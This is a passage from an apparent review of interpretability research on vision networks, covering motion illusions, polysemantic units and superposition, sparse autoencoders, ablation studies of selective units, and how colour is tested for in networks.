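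Some trained networks, however, evidently respond to patterns that also affect people. *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (2021) used PredNet to design new pictures and collected evidence that people see movement in them. In *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (2022), Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues tested 1,500 pictures and found that their networks clearly separated a group of illusions from the other images. These results don't establish that the networks and people respond for the same reason.

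*The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) gives a simpler explanation that doesn't involve prediction. Its model adds up the outputs of standard motion detectors, each of which correlates brightness at different points and times. If those outputs level off at high values before the model adds them, movement signals that would otherwise cancel leave a remainder in one direction, which reproduces the illusion. The model also predicts a weak reversal that people see with certain shades of grey. PredNet can't reproduce this reversal because it predicts no rotation in grey.

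Bach and Atala-Gérard apply their model to a picture that suddenly appears or that shifts when the eyes move. Repeating a still picture leaves out these changes, which may help explain why Rosario and colleagues found in 2026 that most motion-estimating networks output little or no movement for it. A fairer test would add a sudden onset or small shifts like those caused by eye movements.

### The roles of task, images and architecture

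These experiments make it possible to attribute some motion properties to particular causes.

| Property | Most likely source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preferred velocities in MotionNet's output | Task | Each output unit stands for one labelled velocity |
| Preference for horizontal and vertical movement | Still-image statistics | Rotating the photographs rotates the preference |
| Slower estimates at low contrast | Still-image statistics | Reversing the link between speed and contrast reverses the bias |
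| Broad temporal tuning in FlowNetS | Architecture | The network receives only two frames |
| Correct estimates for large bars in FlowNetS | Architecture | Widening the receptive field extends the range |

A network needs access to several frames to become direction selective, but that access alone isn't enough. Mineault's group also trained networks on two kinds of video with a self-supervised method, which needs no labels. The first layer became selective for both orientation and direction when trained on simulated self-motion, but only for orientation when trained on clips of human actions. Since the method was the same, the difference must have come from the content of the videos. One possible reason is that posture and background account for much of an action clip, while self-motion shifts almost the whole image.

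Designers can also build direction selectivity in from the start. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling Human Visual Motion Processing with Trainable Motion Energy Sensing*, gave their model 256 units that each combine two direction-selective filters, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle relative to the other. The unit squares the two responses and adds them:

E = (response of filter 1)² + (response of filter 2)²

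Squaring the filter outputs makes the result the same for a pattern and its negative, and using two filters makes it largely independent of where the stripes fall. A second stage links places with similar motion, even when they are far apart in the image, and repeatedly combines their signals. Most first-stage units responded to the components of a plaid, while pattern-selective units became more common in the second stage. The model's motion estimates for natural scenes were also closer to people's than other computer-vision models' estimates were.

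This model's equations already include direction-selective units, so finding them is no evidence that training creates them. But training did set each unit's preferred direction, spatial frequency and temporal frequency. When Sun and colleagues fixed these preferences at evenly spaced values instead, the model's motion estimates became significantly worse.

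## Testing whether a unit carries one feature and whether the network uses it

A clean tuning curve for hue or direction can be misleading, because the unit may also respond to features that the experimenter never varied, and the network may classify images just as well without that unit.

### Several features in one unit

Unit 55 in mixed4e, one of the later layers of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images generated for the unit contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than one common pattern, so Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that it responds to some subtle property these things share.

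Such units make a network much harder to explain. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. These units can also mislead someone studying colour. A unit that responded to green and to car fronts would have a normal hue tuning curve if the experimenter tested it only with flat colours.

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition: a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, which is a particular combination of responses. For example, a layer with two units could store three features like this:

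- red: (1, 0)
- fur: (0.71, 0.71)
- curve: (0, 1)

Both units are now polysemantic, since the first responds to red and fur and the second to curves and fur. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the two responses by the two numbers in the feature's direction and adds the results. A picture containing only red gives a reading of 1 for red, but also 0.71 for fur. This unwanted overlap is called interference. A bias of −0.71 followed by rectification removes it if only one feature is present.

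| Features present | Unit responses | Red reading | Fur reading | Curve reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Curve | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Red and curve | (1, 1) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

When red and a curve occur together, the fur reading is more than twice what real fur produces, so the arrangement works well only if the features rarely coincide. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) summarises the experiments behind this account, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained toy networks on artificial data with known features. The networks reduced their errors by representing several features in overlapping directions. Colour in general seems poorly suited to this, because nearly every photograph contains some, but a particular hue may be rare enough.

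However, a polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes that units can become polysemantic incidentally and that even a network with random weights may contain polysemantic units. Several units can also represent a feature together without being polysemantic. An essay from Anthropic discusses ways of representing coloured shapes. If a layer has some units for colour and others for shape, a red circle activates one colour unit and one shape unit, each with a single meaning.

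### Recovering directions with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the feature directions from a layer's activity alone. Its encoder turns the activity x into a list of feature strengths fᵢ, and its decoder rebuilds the activity from them. In the notation of Gorton, whose autoencoders found the missing curve features in InceptionV1, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant. The standard encoder, as Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set it out, is a single layer of weights followed by a function such as rectification, so no strength is negative. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimise

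L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

λ sets the size of the penalty for using many or strong features, as in Belsten and colleagues' model of natural colours. Either the directions must have a fixed length or the penalty must account for their length. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

In the two-unit example, the autoencoder could explain activity of (0.71, 0.71) as fur with a strength of 1, or as red and a curve with strengths of 0.71 each. The penalty is λ for the first explanation and 1.42λ for the second, so it favours fur, which is correct. But it also favours fur for (1, 1), where the picture contained red and a curve. Strong fur would produce the same activity, so no method that uses only this layer's activity could tell the two cases apart.

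Gorton's autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as there were units, and were trained on 5 billion samples of activity from ImageNet photographs. Most positions in a photograph produce only small responses, so Gorton sampled strongly active positions more often. To interpret a feature, Gorton used generated images and photographs drawn at random from ten levels of activity, so that the interpretation didn't rest only on the strongest examples.

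In the clearest colour result, the autoencoder separated colour contrast from the other features of unit 44 in conv2d1. It also split a mixed3b unit that preferred boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic survey. The report includes no hue tuning curves, so it is unclear whether the colour features are more sharply tuned than the colour units or merely different.

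### Whether directions are easier to understand

The best evidence on colour comes from *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), which scores a unit or direction by how similar its five most activating images are to one another. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, a related similarity test predicted people's choices in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment fairly well, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

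Klindt and colleagues then compared 256 units in an early layer of another ResNet-50, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with directions from several methods. The most successful method was k-means, which sorts patterns of activity into groups and uses each group's centre as a direction. Its directions scored higher than both single units and directions from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers also used software to predict which of two images would activate a direction more. The advantage over single units was largest when the software compared images by colour, and smaller when it compared them by structure or object class.

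This suggests that single units are a particularly poor guide to how a layer represents colour. However, the colour comparison used only the average colour of each image. A direction that detects grass would score well because images of grass are mostly green, so the result does not establish that the directions detect colour.

*Local vs distributed representations* (2024), from Colin's group, compared units with directions in human experiments. It concludes that directions are the better basis for interpretation and contribute more to the network's decisions. Colin and colleagues later studied six vision transformers but tested only autoencoder features, so their results can't show whether these were easier to understand than units. They also left out features active on more than 10% of image patches. This removed at most about 90 candidates per network, but a feature for a common colour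 such as sky blue could easily be among them.

Chiaburu and colleagues are more sceptical. They adapted an automatic test from language models, which works as follows for each feature:

1. Divide photographs into a 4 × 4 grid and have software describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
2. Give a language model the descriptions and the feature's activity for five photographs that activate it strongly, and ask what the feature represents.
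3. Have the model use this explanation to predict the activity in ten other photographs, five of which activate the feature strongly.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activity.

Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and dataset, every autoencoder reproduced at least 89% of the variance in the activity, yet the average test score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that people can understand the features. Common measures of autoencoder quality mostly correlated only weakly or moderately with one another and with the new score.

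Some of the autoencoders were hardly sparse, which may have lowered their scores. One type had about half its features active at once and averaged 0.26, while the sparsest type, with under 1% active, averaged 0.35. But sparsity doesn't fully explain the scores, because a type with 20% active averaged only 0.08. The test also needs more checking, because its correlation of 0.62 with the scores of 16 people is based on two features and 14 images, and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

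Autoencoder features may also be unstable. Gorton's double-curve feature weakened when the penalty increased, and Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that describe autoencoder features as fragile or unreliable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that automatic scores can be much the same for a trained language model and a random one. One safeguard would be to fit the autoencoder several times to the trained network, with different starting weights and penalties, and once to an untrained copy. A colour feature that appears in every trained version but not in the untrained one is more likely to reflect something the network learned.

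### What happens when a unit is silenced

Later layers may not use a unit or direction even if it represents colour well, so the experimenter has to intervene on its activity to test whether they do. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also call for evidence from interventions when studying autoencoder features.

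The simplest such intervention is ablation, which fixes a unit's response at zero for every image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to test whether the units that respond most selectively to one class matter most to the network. To measure selectivity, they used the mean-activity measure that Gale and colleagues later tested. It compares a unit's average response to its preferred class with its average response to all the others, and ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

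A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on it. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studies of highly selective units, including studies that generate an image for each unit, may be misleading.

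Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found a similar pattern in AlexNet and VGG-19. They deleted units one at a time from the two fully connected layers before the class scores and measured the change in the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. On average, deleting a unit raised the loss slightly, by about 0.05% in AlexNet's first fully connected layer. But deleting one highly selective unit lowered it by 0.051%, while deleting a less selective one raised it by 0.293%. Deleting more selective units tended to do less damage, with a correlation between selectivity and damage of −0.43 in that layer and only −0.09 in the next.

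Selective units may still be useful despite these results. Kanda and colleagues examined 597 selective units in AlexNet whose deletion improved the overall loss. Deleting a unit made the loss worse for its own category and better for the others. The improvement in the other categories is unsurprising, because the researchers chose units whose deletion improved the overall loss, and the other 999 categories make up most of that loss. The selection didn't guarantee that a unit's own category would suffer, so that harm is better evidence that the network uses these units. When the researchers deleted many units at once, the network performed best if it kept a mixture of selective and less selective ones.

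*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) also argues, against Morcos and colleagues, that selectivity predicts a unit's importance for particular classes reasonably well, even if it is a poor predictor of the unit's effect on overall accuracy. Suppose silencing a unit lowers accuracy on Granny Smith apples from 80% to 30%. With 1,000 equally common classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points, and a small gain on other classes could cancel that drop.

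### Training a network without selective units

Ablation has a more basic limitation, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, set out to avoid. It removes a unit from a network that trained with that unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop a selective unit at all. Leavitt and Morcos instead trained networks to minimise

classification loss − α × (average class selectivity)

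A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, discouraging selectivity raised accuracy by more than two percentage points. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a negative α could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, or by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

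Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether the selectivity had shifted from single units to combinations of units, and found that it had fallen there too. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from this work that the class selectivity of single units may be a red herring. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that suppressing selectivity during the first rounds of training impairs learning, so selective units may help a network to learn even if the finished network could do without them.

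### Why these results do not settle the case for colour

A unit can be selective for a colour without being selective for a class, and vice versa. For example, a unit that responds to green wherever it occurs might have an average response of 1.2 for tree frogs and 0.8 for all other classes, since many photographs contain leaves or grass. Its class selectivity is (1.2 − 0.8)/(1.2 + 0.8) = 0.2, which is low. But if it doesn't respond at all to grey versions of those photographs, its colour selectivity index is 1. Morcos and colleagues would have counted this unit among the less selective ones, whose removal did at least as much damage as removing the more selective ones. Their results are therefore compatible with colour units being very important. They say that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features.

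Orientation is a closer comparison for colour because both are simple properties of the image. Leavitt and Morcos recount that Ukita found in 2018 that ablating highly orientation-selective units reduced accuracy more than ablating less selective ones. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) specifies that this was true in shallow layers and that ablating filters in deeper layers had little overall effect. Many colour units are also in shallow layers, so they could well behave the same way, but this needs to be tested by ablating colour units themselves.

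Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, came close to such an experiment. They trained two copies of a version of AlexNet with 48 large first-layer filters. One copy received sharp colour photographs throughout, while the other received blurred grey photographs for the first half of training, to imitate an infant's limited vision. They then removed increasing numbers of either the most or the least colour-sensitive filters.

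In the network whose training started with blurred grey images, removing the least colour-sensitive filters reduced accuracy more than removing the most colour-sensitive ones. Removing fewer than a quarter of the least colour-sensitive filters also eliminated this network's tendency to classify by overall shape instead of texture. Both differences were smaller in the network with ordinary training. So how much a network depends on its colour filters varies with its training images. The researchers also repeated the removals with filters ranked by how fine a pattern they prefer, and the difference was again larger in the network that started with blurred grey images. But they removed filters in groups and never ranked them by hue, so the study doesn't show whether a filter for a particular hue matters for objects of that hue.

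### Taking the colour out of the images

Many more studies remove colour from the photographs than from the network. Rafegas and colleagues, who counted the colour-selective units in VGG-M, also tested the network on ImageNet photographs in colour and in grey. Without colour, top-1 accuracy fell from 72.5% to 48.9%, and top-5 accuracy, which counts a photograph as correct if the right class is among the top five choices, fell from 89.9% to 73.6%. VGG-M evidently depends on colour a good deal, though not entirely.

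*Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) also tested wrongly coloured photographs, made by exchanging the colour channels so that, for instance, a red strawberry turned blue. Across six datasets, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training did best on the original colours, worse on grey and worst on wrong colours. People show the same order, with much smaller differences. The network's accuracy fell a lot for photographs of bird species and less for photographs of pets. Three other architectures behaved similarly, so the dependence on colour seems to come mainly from the task and the images. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced this dependence, and random colour changes during training reduced it further.

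A drop in accuracy on grey images can overstate how much colour information the task requires. Grey photographs are unfamiliar to a network trained in colour, and unfamiliar images tend to lower accuracy. Training a second network on grey images from the start helps control for this. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* reports that networks trained on colour photographs were more accurate overall than those trained on grey ones, so colour carries useful information. But in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, networks trained first on grey and then on colour images coped better with grey images than those trained only in colour. Part of the 24-point drop in VGG-M is therefore probably due to unfamiliarity.

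Even with this control, a grey photograph changes the input to every unit at once, so it can show that a network uses colour but not which units are involved.

### Redundant units

Silencing colour units one at a time can underestimate their importance when several units contribute to the same class. Suppose three units for green each add 2 to the score for Granny Smith, and the network chooses that class only if the score exceeds 3. Silencing any one unit lowers the score from 6 to 4, so the answer doesn't change and each unit looks unnecessary. Silencing two lowers the score to 2, and the network misclassifies the apple.

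Real networks seem to have this kind of redundancy. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* cites evidence that silencing two units together often does more damage than the sum of silencing each alone. Redundancy is likely for colour too, because neighbouring members of InceptionV1's hue families respond to some of the same hues.

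Redundancy among units is a strong reply to a negative result from a single ablation, but it also changes the claim. If only the group of units matters, the group is the better candidate for a perceptual analogue, and one unit's tuning curve describes only part of it. The reply also needs its own evidence. For class selectivity, redundancy can't be the full explanation, because Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity in all units together and accuracy held up. Nobody seems to have trained a classifier with a corresponding penalty on colour selectivity. The nearest equivalent is the networks in *Planckian Jitter* that learned to ignore hue, which were worse at identifying flowers in small images.

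### A causal test for a colour unit

Lesion studies of other features provide useful models. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes silencing emotion-selective units and, for comparison, an equal number of random units. The first lowered emotion recognition by as much as 80%, while the second had almost no effect. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes silencing whole groups of units selective for faces or scenes across seven layers and recording the drop for each category, without retraining the network. A convincing test of a unit for green could combine these methods with recoloured photographs:

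1. Recolour photographs to find the classes whose scores depend on green, and choose other classes of similar difficulty whose scores don't. Predict which scores will fall before silencing anything.
2. Remove only the part of the response that depends on colour. If the unit responds with 8 to a green apple and with 3 to a grey copy of the same photograph, set its response to 3. Setting it to 0 would also remove whatever the unit contributes about shape or texture.
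3. Repeat the test with the unit alone, with all units that prefer similar hues, and with equally active units from the same layer that are insensitive to colour. Record changes in the class scores as well as in accuracy, because a redundant unit may shift the score without changing the answer.
4. Add the missing response to a grey photograph, at the position of the apple. The scores should move in the same direction as they do when the apple is really green.
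5. Run the whole test on several copies of the network that started training from different random weights.

If the unit is polysemantic, the experimenter should remove a direction instead of silencing the unit. For feature i of a sparse autoencoder, the experimenter replaces the layer's activity x with x − fᵢdᵢ. When red and fur occur together in the two-unit example, the activity is (1.71, 0.71). Silencing the first unit leaves (0, 0.71), which is too weak for a later unit to detect either red or fur. Subtracting the direction for red leaves (0.71, 0.71), which is the activity for fur alone.

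The network uses the unit as a signal for green if silencing the unit lowers the scores of green-dependent classes much more than those of the comparison classes, and if adding the response raises the green-dependent scores again. If the scores fall this way only when the experimenter silences the whole group, the network uses green but doesn't rely on that unit. A failure in step 4 alone would be harder to interpret, because a strong response to green in an otherwise grey scene may be a pattern of activity that no photograph produces.
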